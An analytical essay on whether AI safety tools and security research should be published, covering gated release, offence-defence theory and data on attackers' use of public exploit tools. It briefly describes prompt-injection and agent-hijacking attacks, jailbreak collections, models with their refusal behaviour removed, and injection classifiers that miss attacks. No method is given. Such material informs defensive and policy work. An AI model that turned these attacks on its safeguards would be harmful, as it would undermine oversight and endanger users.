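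| Paper without code | The method and results | Code, prompts, data or weights | Anyone who cannot rebuild the tool from the description |
| Gated access | The tool, after approval | The tool itself | People who do not apply or do not pass the check |
| Hosted service | Answers to queries | Code and weights | All users, including honest ones |

A delay is easiest to defend when somebody is using the time to make repairs. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) describes how attackers can use safety warnings to control AI agents. Before releasing anything, the researchers notified the makers of every model, browser agent and detector they had tested and gave them at least 90 days, after which they will share the full attack set with researchers who request it. They published their full defence immediately so that nobody had to wait for protection. By contrast, *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*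 (2026) releases testing software but holds back its attack suites until the archival version of the paper is public, a date with no obvious connection to how long defenders need.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the delayed release of AI models in general as a mathematical game. In each round, a developer decides which generation of a model attackers and defenders can each use, and defenders are safer while theirs is more capable. To make the game solvable, the paper assumes that defenders can see how far attackers have got, which real defenders usually can't. The game also can't be used to work out how many weeks a head start should last.

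A paper without code can still be informative. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic describes replacing separate filters for questions and answers with one that reads each answer in the context of the question. It reports that human attackers then found 2.2 times fewer serious weaknesses per attempt. Another company could build on that description, but an attacker with only the description would lack a trained classifier to practise on.

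Leaving out too much also makes a paper useless to honest readers. Microsoft's Paraphrase Project used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that thousands of the variants got past the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) describes the problem and the fix. According to The Tech (2025), the journal *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was not surprised, because the team wanted to keep bad actors from reproducing it.

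The team and the journal settled on gated access, which *Science* had never used before. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, and an expert committee reviews each request. The team sorted its data and code into tiers by hazard, so a low-risk summary needs less protection than the most sensitive files.

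AI researchers have adopted smaller versions of this scheme. *Willing but Unable* (2026) removed the tendency to refuse from models that write code. Under its release plan, only people with an institutional affiliation and a stated research purpose would get the altered models. *DACE* (2026) trains a model for safety by setting an attacking model against it. The paper withheld the attacker's weights and published a cleaned archive of attacks. Anyone who wants the original archive must promise not to misuse it.

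Some restrictions protect less than they appear to. *REPRO* (2026) includes the code for an automated red-teaming tool but not the full collection of attacks the tool found, which the researchers will give to affected vendors. They acknowledge that users can generate their own collections with the code. Withholding the full collection requires an attacker to spend some time and computing power, which may make it worth doing, but it doesn't prevent anyone from generating attacks.

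Gating also works on people who use a model without holding a copy. Daniel Kang, the professor on Fang's team, suggested in Siebel School's *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* that OpenAI offer a limited model to the public and another to authorised developers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes controlling access to individual answers, so that only verified users receive those that could be used for either harmful or harmless purposes. Both approaches require someone to vet users, and *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021) warns that if nobody pays for vetting in poorer countries, people there may have little access to detectors.

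A developer can also host only part of a tool. Google's SynthID-Image uses one program to put an invisible watermark into AI-made pictures and another to detect it. Google can run both internally, open only the detector to trusted partners or the public, or offer both to other companies as a service. *SynthID-Image* (2025) notes that each arrangement changes what an attacker can know. If both programs stay internal, Google can tightly control the queries and the secrets behind the watermark, while companies that use the full service may learn some of those secrets.

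### Secrecy can hide weak defences

The main objection to these restrictions is that people who cannot examine a filter have trouble telling a bad one from a good one. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports an outside test of two public classifiers meant to catch prompt injection. One, from the company Protect AI, flagged none of 19 bundles of files containing attacks. The result is not conclusive, because the testers joined the files together and cut each bundle off at 512 tokens (short pieces of text), so the classifier may not have received some of the malicious instructions. But anyone who doubts the test can download a classifier and try shorter inputs. A customer who got the same result from a hosted filter might not know that it had processed only the beginning of each bundle.

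*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) withholds its private targets, exploit instructions and patches while software makers deal with the flaws. It acknowledges that this limits others' ability to rerun the study.

Supporters of holding tools back reply that outsiders can examine a tool without its being released publicly. OpenAI says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent privately. The testers combined ordinary software flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. The attack was not public while it still worked, and customers did not have to install anything.

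This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it describes private testing under good conditions, with skilled testers and a company that wanted to hear from them. AI Frontiers argues that many outside researchers who find jailbreaks still lack an effective way to report them. Smaller suppliers may not attract government testers. A charity choosing between two closed filters would then have little more than the sellers' assurances to go on.

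## The defence-dominant framing and the model behind it

Advocates of openness mostly describe what small platforms and researchers would do with a published safety tool, while advocates of restraint describe what attackers would do with it. The defence-dominant framing combines both effects in one test. Under it, a tool or piece of knowledge is "defence-dominant", and should be published, if releasing it helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

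Applying the rule requires a theory of who gains from a release and why. Scholars developed that theory in stages, starting with work on wars between states.

### From armies to published information

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its best-known form in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). States have no higher authority to protect them, and what one state does to make itself safer tends to make others less safe. Jervis argued that this problem eases when defence has the advantage over offence. Offence has the advantage, in his sense, when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. One way to judge this is to ask whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack.

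Jervis thought it also mattered whether anyone could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. He quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, a British railway would give Britain a defensive advantage, while a Russian one would give Russia an offensive advantage. A red-teaming tool is similarly ambiguous, because its effect depends on whose system the user runs it against.

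Peter Swire, a legal scholar, moved the question from weapons to information. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he began with two slogans that cannot both hold everywhere: "there is no security through obscurity", from computer security experts, and "loose lips sink ships", from the Second World War. He sorted disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they improve the defence.

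| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: disclose |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: weigh the two effects |

Most of the dispute over AI safety tools concerns those that could help both defenders and attackers. A collection of working jailbreaks, for example, could be valuable to people who train filters and to people who want to get past them.

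Swire also explained why soldiers and programmers had reached opposite rules. A hidden defence works best against the first attack. Attackers can easily probe a firewall, a mass-market program or an encryption algorithm many times and learn from each attempt, so secrecy becomes less effective. Secrecy also suits an army because the army can identify its own people and order them to install a new defence. Disclosure does more good when a defence has many outside users and nobody can give them orders or reach only the friendly ones. Thousands of small websites that need a content filter nearly fit this description. The few companies that run the largest AI models could more easily share a warning among themselves.

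Even so, Swire thought supporters of open source often underrated secrecy. They assumed that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to other people. In practice, at least one of these assumptions is often wrong.

Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, rejected Swire's claim that there is "no logical or necessary difference between cybersecurity and physical security". Aitel pointed out that people know if someone has stolen their chair but may not know if someone has hacked their computer. His objection bears on Swire's point about repeated attacks, because an attacker learns from every attempt, but a defender can't learn from attempts they never notice.

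Political scientists then asked when a government should publish information that terrorists might use. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, complained that officials usually count the steps a terrorist would need to exploit a piece of information, and withhold it if the number is small. This leaves out what everyone else could do with the information. Shapiro and Siegel divided such information into three kinds.

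- Organisational information concerns how terrorist groups operate. Researchers can use it to find a group's weak points, but the group can use it to correct them.
- General information, such as data on telephone networks or milk processing, can lead either side to weaknesses that the government did not know about.
- Target-specific information reveals weaknesses that the government already knows about.

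Two cases show how releasing information can help defenders. In the first, two researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to study a US border-control system and found that terrorists could evade it by reducing the quality of their prints. They also found that taking prints from more fingers when a person's prints were poor solved the problem, even against people who knew about the measure. In the second, published government reports on weak security at nuclear power plants helped to overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. Plant owners bear only part of the harm from an attack, so they tend to spend too little on preventing one, and publicity puts pressure on them to spend more.

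A list of failed terrorist plots would be more troublesome. Researchers would find it invaluable, but terrorist groups would also learn a great deal from it, because each one sees only its own failures.

Shapiro and Siegel concluded that a government should often release information when it can draw on the wider society's skills better than terrorists can use what it releases. Their model assumes a government that wants the best outcome for society, but companies also have other motives. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, assessed the effects of disclosure on security and on competition largely independently of each other.

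In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe defined the offence-defence balance as the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks" and studied how it shifts as both sides invest more. They found that in some conflicts, including the search for software flaws, extra investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Shevlane and Dafoe adopted this definition a year later and applied the concept to a single item of knowledge, asking how much that knowledge benefits each side in an existing conflict.

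### Anderson's symmetry argument

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that making flaws easier or harder to find helps attackers and defenders equally. Anyone who says that openness favours one side has to answer this argument, which annoyed many supporters of open source. Anderson explained it in a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

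The argument starts from a known pattern in software testing. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, so progress slows. After *t* tests, the chance that the next test causes a failure is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code.

Now suppose the owner hides the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. Hiding the code has two effects.

1. The defenders' *t* tests accomplish only as much as *t*/λ tests would have done on open code. More bugs remain, and someone who could read the code would now have a chance of about λ*K*/*t* of finding one at each attempt.
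2. The attacker cannot read the code either, so each attempt is only 1/λ as effective. The chance of success falls back to *K*/*t*.

The two λs cancel. If λ is 5, a bug that took ten minutes to find now takes everyone fifty minutes. A product that needed 10,000 hours of testing to average about 10,000 hours between failures still needs 10,000 hours of testing.

Anderson did not conclude that openness makes no difference in practice. He compared his result to a theorem in economics that, under ideal conditions, every well-behaved type of auction raises the same amount of money. When European governments auctioned mobile-phone frequencies, small differences in the rules led to huge revenues in Britain and Denmark and very little in the Netherlands and Austria. The theorem was still useful because it identified the conditions that auction designers had to watch.

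The symmetry between open and closed systems also holds only if the program contains many independent bugs, people find them at random, and the owner fixes each one as soon as somebody finds it. Anderson lists many ways in which real systems depart from these conditions.

Defenders may have access that attackers lack. If engineers test a program with the source code and attackers don't have it, flaws are λ times harder for the attackers to find. Anderson expected this advantage to disappear quickly in a large commercial product, even if λ were as high as 100, because tens of thousands of outside testers soon do far more testing than a few dozen insiders. The advantage might last longer for a safety filter that few outsiders test.

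Bugs may also be related, so that finding one leads to others. The processors that banks use to protect customers' PINs had been around for about twenty years with little attention from outside the industry. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Defenders can also benefit when bugs are related. Stack overflows, a common type of memory error, helped attackers at first, but researchers later built tools against the whole type.

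A large number of rare bugs favours attackers. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one and should find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours would find about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1 per cent of the total, and would almost certainly miss the one the attacker uses. Anderson notes a disturbing extension of this argument by the researcher Eric Rescorla. If bugs are truly unrelated, fixing one hardly makes a program safer, while announcing it makes every unpatched copy trivial to attack.

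The number and motives of the testers also matter. Hostile testers find more flaws than evaluators paid by the vendor. After Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption.

Anderson's argument is a problem for both mindsets because openness helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, and secrecy makes flaws harder for both to find. To justify a release or a refusal, a developer has to say which condition fails and whether that helps attackers or defenders. Anderson wanted measurements and suggested studying programs that had split into open and closed versions.

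### The factors in Shevlane and Dafoe's model

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a systematic way to look for such differences. They list the factors that determine how much a publication helps attackers cause harm, and those that determine how much it helps defenders prevent it.

| Factor | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession | Would they discover the knowledge themselves or get it from other attackers? | Would they reach the same insight anyway? Do they already know about the threat? |
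| Absorption and application | Will they read and understand the release? What else do they need? Can they turn defensive knowledge into an attack? | Will they read and understand it? What else do they need? Can they turn knowledge of an attack into a defence? |
| Resources for finding a solution | | How many more people will work on one? |
| Availability of a solution | | Is the weakness fundamental or superficial? Can defenders detect the attack, and is detection enough? Would the attack overwhelm any defence? |
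| Spreading the solution | | Can one organisation impose it, or must many people act? How readily will they adopt it? |

Counterfactual possession means that someone would have obtained the knowledge without the release, so the release makes little difference to them. A publication can give defenders an idea for a defence or alert them to a danger, and they might have had either without it. An alert is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and the publication reveals one, but redundant when a technology has one misuse that is already obvious to everybody.

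Another reason researchers often give for discounting the harm is that some other team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument because every team could use it to excuse itself. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make. This makes sense among researchers who might agree on a common policy. It is less convincing if the other team would ignore an agreement, because holding back would then disadvantage defenders without denying attackers anything.

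Absorption capacity is the ability to understand a release and use it. It depends partly on how complete the release is. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a large investment in equipment and further knowledge. It also depends on transferability, which is how easily knowledge meant for defence can be used for attack, and vice versa. For example, a detector's design may show a forger how to evade it, but the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

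Defenders face more questions in the table than attackers do. An attacker has to obtain the knowledge, understand it and use it. Defenders have to do the same, then find a solution, if there is one, and get it to everyone who needs it. A paper that both sides understand equally well can therefore still favour attackers. A finished safety tool has an advantage over such a paper because it may already be the solution, so that defenders only have to distribute it. Shevlane and Dafoe accordingly suggest that researchers could tilt a release towards defence by preparing and publishing defensive tools and guidance.

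The stakes multiply the effect of publishing a flaw, whether good or bad, so publishing a flaw in Facebook matters more than publishing the same flaw in a small website.

The list barely covers the fact that people who download an AI model can change it. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, include adaptability as a separate factor. If a model is easy to retrain, defenders can respond quickly to a new threat, but attackers can also repurpose the model. A developer who releases a filter's weights therefore has to consider both what the filter does at release and what people could turn it into.

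### Who gains most from a release

A publication most helps attackers of intermediate skill, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". The most skilled attackers gain little because they could have made the discovery themselves, and the least skilled gain little because they cannot use it.

The size of the zone depends on what the developer publishes. If the developer publishes a discovery that only a few of the world's best scientists could have made, the zone extends almost to the top of the scale, because even highly skilled attackers would not have had it otherwise. If the release is ready to run, the zone extends towards the bottom. Each part of a release has its own zone, so published code matters most to one group of people and published weights to another.

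A government that runs disinformation campaigns might well have its own AI researchers, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue that people should consider all potential wrongdoers, many of whom have less talent and computing power. A developer therefore can't dismiss the danger by pointing to the strongest attackers.

Defenders also have a middle range, organisations that can run a filter but lack the means to build one, and much of the benefit would go to them. Shevlane and Dafoe thought large platforms were the defenders most likely to reach an insight without help, because Facebook already employed many AI researchers. A charity with no engineers might be unable to install even a free filter. Hands-on support of the kind ROOST offers would extend the range to organisations with less technical skill.

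### Why software flaws differ from AI research

Shevlane and Dafoe call knowledge of software flaws "comparatively defence-dominant". A patch is quick to write and deliver, and it usually removes the flaw completely. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw even if nobody publishes it, because new flaws appear constantly and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore consider coordinated disclosure reasonable.

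Other fields lack these advantages. Research on how to make a virus helps defenders less if nobody can produce a vaccine, as with HIV. An oil facility cannot easily block an attacking drone's path, because the drone can approach many points from many directions. Publishing uranium enrichment research in the 1960s would have made it easier for India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities without giving either much protection.

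AI misuse is often hard to patch because it exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive by phone. The "vulnerability" was that people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Some researchers had proposed warning the public about machine-written text, but people who become more suspicious of everything they read may also stop believing what is true.

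Automatic detection is only a partial answer. Attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, as the Grover team's tests suggested. Even a good detector may be impractical. To catch the fake executive, someone might have to monitor telephone calls, pay for a lot of computing and accept some false alarms.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They called their analysis preliminary and supported it with reasoning and examples rather than a count of cases.

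Shevlane and Dafoe were also writing about AI research in general, and many of their examples are systems that produce text or speech. Not all safety tools resemble these. Google's Big Sleep finds flaws that programmers can patch, so much of the favourable reasoning about software flaws applies to it. Deepfake detectors face the social problem that Shevlane and Dafoe describe. Content filters have something in common with both. The owner of a hosted filter can improve it for every customer at once, but filters may always be somewhat vulnerable to unexpected phrasing.

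The model excludes the benefits of openness that are unrelated to preventing attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe mention economic growth, scientific progress, international cooperation among scientists and greater public control over science. They say that these benefits could outweigh a loss of security, and that their model should be only one input to a decision. The defence-dominant rule is therefore stricter than the model behind it. A developer who followed the rule literally would withhold a tool that helped attackers slightly more than defenders, even if releasing it would save hundreds of small companies from building the same software themselves.

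Shevlane and Dafoe also focus on deliberate misuse, although they suggest that their questions could apply to accidents. Careless users would take the place of attackers, and the main remedy would be to fix the technology, possibly before releasing it. This extension would cover the mistakes by well-meaning developers that concerned the Columbia Convening.

### An invented example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. A developer is considering whether to publish a filter that protects websites against a certain kind of fraud. The websites at risk lose a total of 100 units a year, spread evenly among them.

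On the defenders' side, 60% of the websites have no such filter. Half of these would adopt the published one, and it would prevent 40% of their losses. The release would save 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12 units a year.

There are also 200 potential attackers, of whom 30% don't already have the filter or an equally useful substitute to practise against. Ten per cent of these have the skill to exploit a copy, and each one who does causes one extra unit of loss. The release would therefore add 200 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 1 = 6 units of loss a year. Defenders gain 12 units and lose 6, so under the rule the filter should be published.

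Now suppose that AI assistants become better at helping people with little skill, and the share of these attackers who can exploit the filter rises from 10% to 30%. The harm rises to 18 units, and publishing leaves defenders 6 units worse off. Publishing breaks even when the share is 20%.

| Invented case | Losses prevented | Losses added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 12 | 6 | +6 |
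| AI help raises attackers' ability from 10% to 30% | 12 | 18 | −6 |
| AI help also raises defenders' adoption from 50% to 100% | 24 | 18 | +6 |

The last row is there because AI could also help a small website install the filter. Patrick Fussell warns that AI helps inexperienced attackers. That is a reason to redo the calculation, but it doesn't settle the result unless defenders gain less from the same help.

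The result also depends heavily on who would have an equivalent filter without the release. If none of the 200 attackers had one, the original cost would be 20 units instead of 6, and the developer should withhold the filter. If every website already had an equally good one, the release would save nothing.

### A tool, a piece of knowledge and a field of conflict

People use "defence-dominant" to mean three different things: that a tool is more useful for protection than for attack, that publishing a piece of knowledge helps defenders more than attackers, or that defenders have the advantage in a whole field of conflict, such as cyber security. People arguing about release often shift between these meanings.

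Knowledge of a defensive tool is not necessarily defence-dominant. A minefield can protect a border, but publishing a map of it would mainly help the invader, and the defending army would learn little from outsiders' comments. The same could be true of a safety filter that relied on secret details, even if the filter only protected people.

Knowledge can also help defenders more than attackers in a field where attackers have the overall advantage. Attackers have a large advantage in Anderson's example of a program with a million rare bugs. Telling the vendor's customers about one of those bugs could still help them more than it helped attackers, provided that a patch existed and they installed it quickly. A claim about the whole field describes the overall balance before and after a release, but a developer has to judge how the release would change that balance.

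Knowing whether a field favours offence or defence doesn't show how well off the people in it are. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, but as the advantage shifts towards offence, their welfare first falls and then rises.

Corsi and colleagues point out that an AI system can be offence-dominant in one area of use and defence-dominant in another. They regard most advanced AI as neutral in itself and say the outcome depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. They think attackers often have an advantage, but describe the overall balance as "unclear and often contentious".

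The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI in cyber security. Even if somebody answered that question for the field as a whole, a developer would still have to examine a particular filter or bug-finding tool.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, applies the idea on a larger scale. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect others than to harm them, such as those that secure computers or stop infections from spreading, rather than speed up or slow down all technology. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he discussed what else might be necessary if extremely powerful AI arrives soon, including legal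 liability and a way to cut available computing power temporarily.

Buterin mainly asks which technologies people should build, whereas the defence-dominant rule concerns what they should publish. Someone could agree with him that the world needs better detectors of AI-made content and still think developers should keep the detectors' weights private.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that nobody has measured the inputs. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) praised Swire's paper but called his model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks effects as high or low without numbers. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise say that much more work is needed on how to measure and weigh their factors. In the invented example, a developer with a security mindset could put the attackers' ability at 25% and an enthusiast for openness could put it at 10%, and the calculation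 would support what each already believed.

Shapiro and Siegel valued their model because it forces people to consider every part of the trade-off, including the benefits of disclosure that officials tended to ignore, though they did not expect it to produce surprising answers. A rough calculation also shows which disagreement matters. The two developers in the example only need to find out whether more or less than 20% of the attackers could exploit the filter, which they could test by giving copies to people with different levels of skill.

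Researchers have measured some effects of disclosure in computer security. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that full disclosure did not change the total volume of attacks but made them happen earlier in the life of a flaw. The effect was greater when many flaws were being reported at once, which suggests that attackers may take advantage of busy periods. These results can't be used to estimate figures for an AI filter, but they show that a yearly total can miss important differences in timing, since an attack that arrives before the patch may do more damage than the same attack a month later.

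Another objection is that averages hide rare disasters. Suppose the filter in the invented example also creates a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that does 10,000 units of damage. This adds 10 units of expected damage, which turns the gain of 6 into a loss of 4. But there is about a 99% chance of no such attack in the first ten years, so the release would probably look like a success in the developer's records.

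Including the disaster in the calculation is only a partial reply, because estimates of very small probabilities are unreliable. A developer could also refuse any release that might contribute to a loss above some limit, regardless of the average outcome. This is reasonable for the most dangerous material, but applying the limit only to losses from release would repeat the mistake that Shapiro and Siegel criticised, because withholding a defence can also lead to a disaster that people could have used it to stop.

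The answer can also change over time. In Anderson's account, attackers were the first to benefit from stack overflows, and tools that worked against all such overflows came later. AI models may change the balance faster, as the jump from 10% to 30% in the invented example is meant to show.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should judge the models and methods likely to follow from a paper, not just the paper's current version. Some people had objected to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 because the model's text was hard to steer towards a chosen message, but later models soon began to overcome that weakness. Forecasts of this kind are uncertain, and a developer who assumed the worst about every future improvement would never publish anything. Repeating the calculation at intervals is easier than forecasting, but a new answer comes too late for weights the developer has already published.

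## Would attackers have the tools anyway?

In the invented example, publishing the filter added 6 units of loss when 30% of attackers lacked an equivalent, and 20 units when all of them lacked one. People who favour release often assume a value for this share, arguing that attackers will get the tool anyway and that withholding it denies them nothing. Most AI safety tools are too new to test this claim on. But security professionals have published attack software for more than twenty years, and researchers have tried to measure how criminals and governments use it.

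### Metasploit, Mimikatz and command-and-control frameworks

Offensive security tools are attack programs that people publish or sell for authorised testing. Metasploit collects working exploits for known flaws, so a tester can run one against a client's system instead of writing it. Mimikatz extracts passwords from a Windows computer that the tester has already entered. Command-and-control frameworks, such as the free program Empire, let a tester manage many compromised computers from one place. Testers use these tools to imitate a real intruder, which shows the client where it is weak and whether its alarms work.

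Litvak (2020), in *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware*, distinguishes finished programs like these from open libraries, which do nothing until somebody builds them into a larger program. Someone who can't program may be able to run Metasploit, whereas a library mainly saves time for people who write their own software. Withholding a library would therefore mostly slow attackers down, while withholding a finished program could stop some of them altogether.

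### Andrew Thompson and the 2019 dispute

In 2019 Andrew Thompson of the security company FireEye argued that people should stop releasing attack tools to everyone on the internet. Miessler's *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control* quotes him as accepting that these tools help testers and that testing serves security. Thompson divided a threat into motive, opportunity and capability. In his scheme, a newly found flaw gives attackers an opportunity, and a program that exploits it automatically gives them a capability. He pointed to FireEye's records of break-ins it had investigated, in which intruders had used Empire, Metasploit and Mimikatz.

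Miessler recounts that the argument started over Empire, before Thompson joined in. Richard Bejtlich, a former security chief at the incident-response firm Mandiant, asked why people were still improving a program that they expected attackers to keep using. The security researcher Amit Serper defended sharing such tools. If state-backed groups could not use Empire, he wrote, "they'll create something unknown for themselves", as they often did already. Defenders would then face an unfamiliar program instead of one they could study.

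The blog post *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* replied at length to Thompson's argument. It argued that attackers' opportunity comes from insecure computers, which their owners can fix, and that free tools help owners find the weaknesses, so restricting them would hurt the organisations with the least protection. The author also doubted that restriction worked, since intruders were running pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial framework sold only to vetted buyers. According to the post, Mimikatz became public only after a clandestine service stole it from its creator at a conference in Russia. That story supports the claim that a government would have had the program anyway, but it doesn't show that ordinary criminals would have.

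The pseudonymous scriptjunkie (2019), in *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, collected arguments from both sides. One was that voluntary restraint might achieve nothing, because most people who release code already believe in sharing it. An opposing argument was that public tools give attackers free, disposable and untraceable capabilities. Caudill (2020), in *Utilitarian Nightmare*, reduced the dispute to whether it is ethical to release tools that let attackers easily exploit flaws they otherwise couldn't. His wording presupposes that some attackers lack the means, which was the point in dispute.

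In *Adding to the Dialogue*, daniel-infosec, one of Thompson's defenders, called Serper's kind of argument the most valid one on the other side, and agreed that financially motivated criminals would write their own tools if nobody published any. But daniel-infosec argued that they would then have to spend time and money on this that they now spend on something else. By this argument, a release can help an attacker who would eventually have succeeded without it. The strength of this argument depends on how much time and money the work would take, and daniel-infosec gave no estimate.

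Bejtlich took Thompson's side in *Security community tools help intruders*. He admitted that when investigators catch a leading group using a public tool, they can't tell whether the group had a private one it chose not to use. He relied more on the argument that the most capable groups are few and attack a limited range of targets, whereas a public release gives the same capability to every intruder, down to the least skilled criminal. He saw no point in asking testers to keep their tools private, and instead asked them to publish ways to detect and block each new tool alongside it.

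### Intezer's map of tools and attackers

The two sides argued largely from experience. Paul Litvak wrote in *VB2020* (2020), a summary of his research at the security company Intezer, that there was very little evidence for either view. He set out to record which groups used which open tools.

Litvak wrote a program that compiled dozens of open libraries in many different ways and recorded patterns in the resulting code. He then searched for those patterns in Intezer's collection of malware. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports. Those figures add up to 109, but ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a total of 129.

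He found users at every skill level. The least skilled pasted in code they did not understand and often forgot to remove text that revealed its origin. More capable criminals adapted the code and combined it with their own. The most sophisticated users, many of them working for governments, built the tools into larger collections or used them sparingly. The most popular tools were remote-access programs and libraries that help malicious code run inside other software.

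A map of this kind can't show what the attackers would have used otherwise, but some of Litvak's details give an indication. Attackers mostly ignored the open programs for stealing saved credentials. He believed they preferred better ones from underground forums, in which case withholding the open versions would have cost them almost nothing. (Mimikatz was very popular, but Litvak classed it with tools for moving between computers on a network.)

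Attackers also rarely used open tools that were hard to understand, even powerful ones. This is some of the best evidence against the claim that attackers would have everything anyway, because an attacker who could easily have built such a tool could presumably have learned to use it.

Other groups had the skill to build their own tools but used public ones for disguise. Turla, a sophisticated group, had relied on Metasploit for the first stage of its intrusions for two years. If an attempt failed, investigators found only traces of a program anybody could have run. Without Metasploit, Turla might have broken into the same networks but would have been easier to identify. The Australian Government's *Copy-Paste Compromises* describes a similar preference in a state-backed attacker that targeted Australian organisations with tools "copied almost identically from open source". The government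 called this attacker sophisticated, so lack of skill may not explain the copying.

Copying code can also make attackers easier to detect. Litvak turned his code patterns into detection rules. By searching for one popular library, Intezer found Lazarus group tools that security products had almost entirely missed. This supports Serper's point that a familiar tool can be better for defenders than an unknown replacement.

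Litvak suggested, based on the map, that people who publish attack tools could make them harder to operate, or put unusual values in the code so that defenders can recognise them. Mimikatz, for example, has one setting that defaults to an implausible ten years. He was still unsure about publishing command-and-control frameworks and remote-access programs, because each gives an intruder nearly everything needed for the next break-in, and he knew of no hard data on the benefits.

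### Exploit code and the timing of attacks

Researchers have better numbers on exploit code, which takes advantage of a particular flaw. Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* covers 59,695 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Kenna, which sold software for deciding what to patch first, commissioned the study and supplied repair records from nearly 500 organisations. Fortinet, a security company, shared data on attacks it had detected, and Cyentia, a data-science firm, analysed the data.

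Exploit code was public for 6.5% of the flaws, sensors recorded attacks on 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Sensors therefore recorded attacks on about 20% of the flaws with public exploit code, compared with about 2.6% of the rest.

| Flaws published 2017–2020 | Share of all flaws | Of these, share exploited |
|---|---|---|
| With public exploit code | 6.5% | 20% |
| Without public exploit code | 93.5% | 2.6% |

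Attackers were about eight times as likely to exploit a flaw if exploit code for it was public. Among the flaws they did exploit, those with public code averaged nearly 15 times as much attack activity and affected six times as many organisations.

The same totals also partly support the other side. About two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code, so attackers either had their own or didn't need any. Attackers also apparently didn't exploit four out of five flaws with published code.

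Kenna and Cyentia also compared exploit code that appeared before a patch with code that appeared after it. Their earlier *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) followed 473 exploited flaws from 2019 and found that attackers were ahead of defenders for about nine of 15 months. When the code came out before the patch, attackers were ahead for 12 months. Early code made attacks come 47 days sooner on average in that study and 98 days sooner in the later one. The researchers warn against reading much into the difference between these two figures, since the measured gap widens the longer they observe.

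They then considered whether early code might help defenders by prompting faster repairs, or by letting them write detection rules sooner, which could make attacks only seem to start earlier. In the first year, organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose code came first and 53 days to fix the others. Detection rules also arrived more slowly when the code came first. For 17% of exploited flaws, sensors picked up an attack on the day the rule went live, which suggests that attacks were already under way, but detections on that day made up less than 0.2% of the total.

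Kenna and Cyentia ruled out only two other explanations for the earlier attacks, though they concluded that they had ruled out all of them. For example, researchers and criminals may be drawn to the same flaws, such as those in widely used products that are easy to break into, in which case attacks would be earlier and more numerous even if nobody published anything. Some code may also become public because attackers are already using it. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* reports that code already existed for more than half of the 473 flaws by the time they entered the standard public list.

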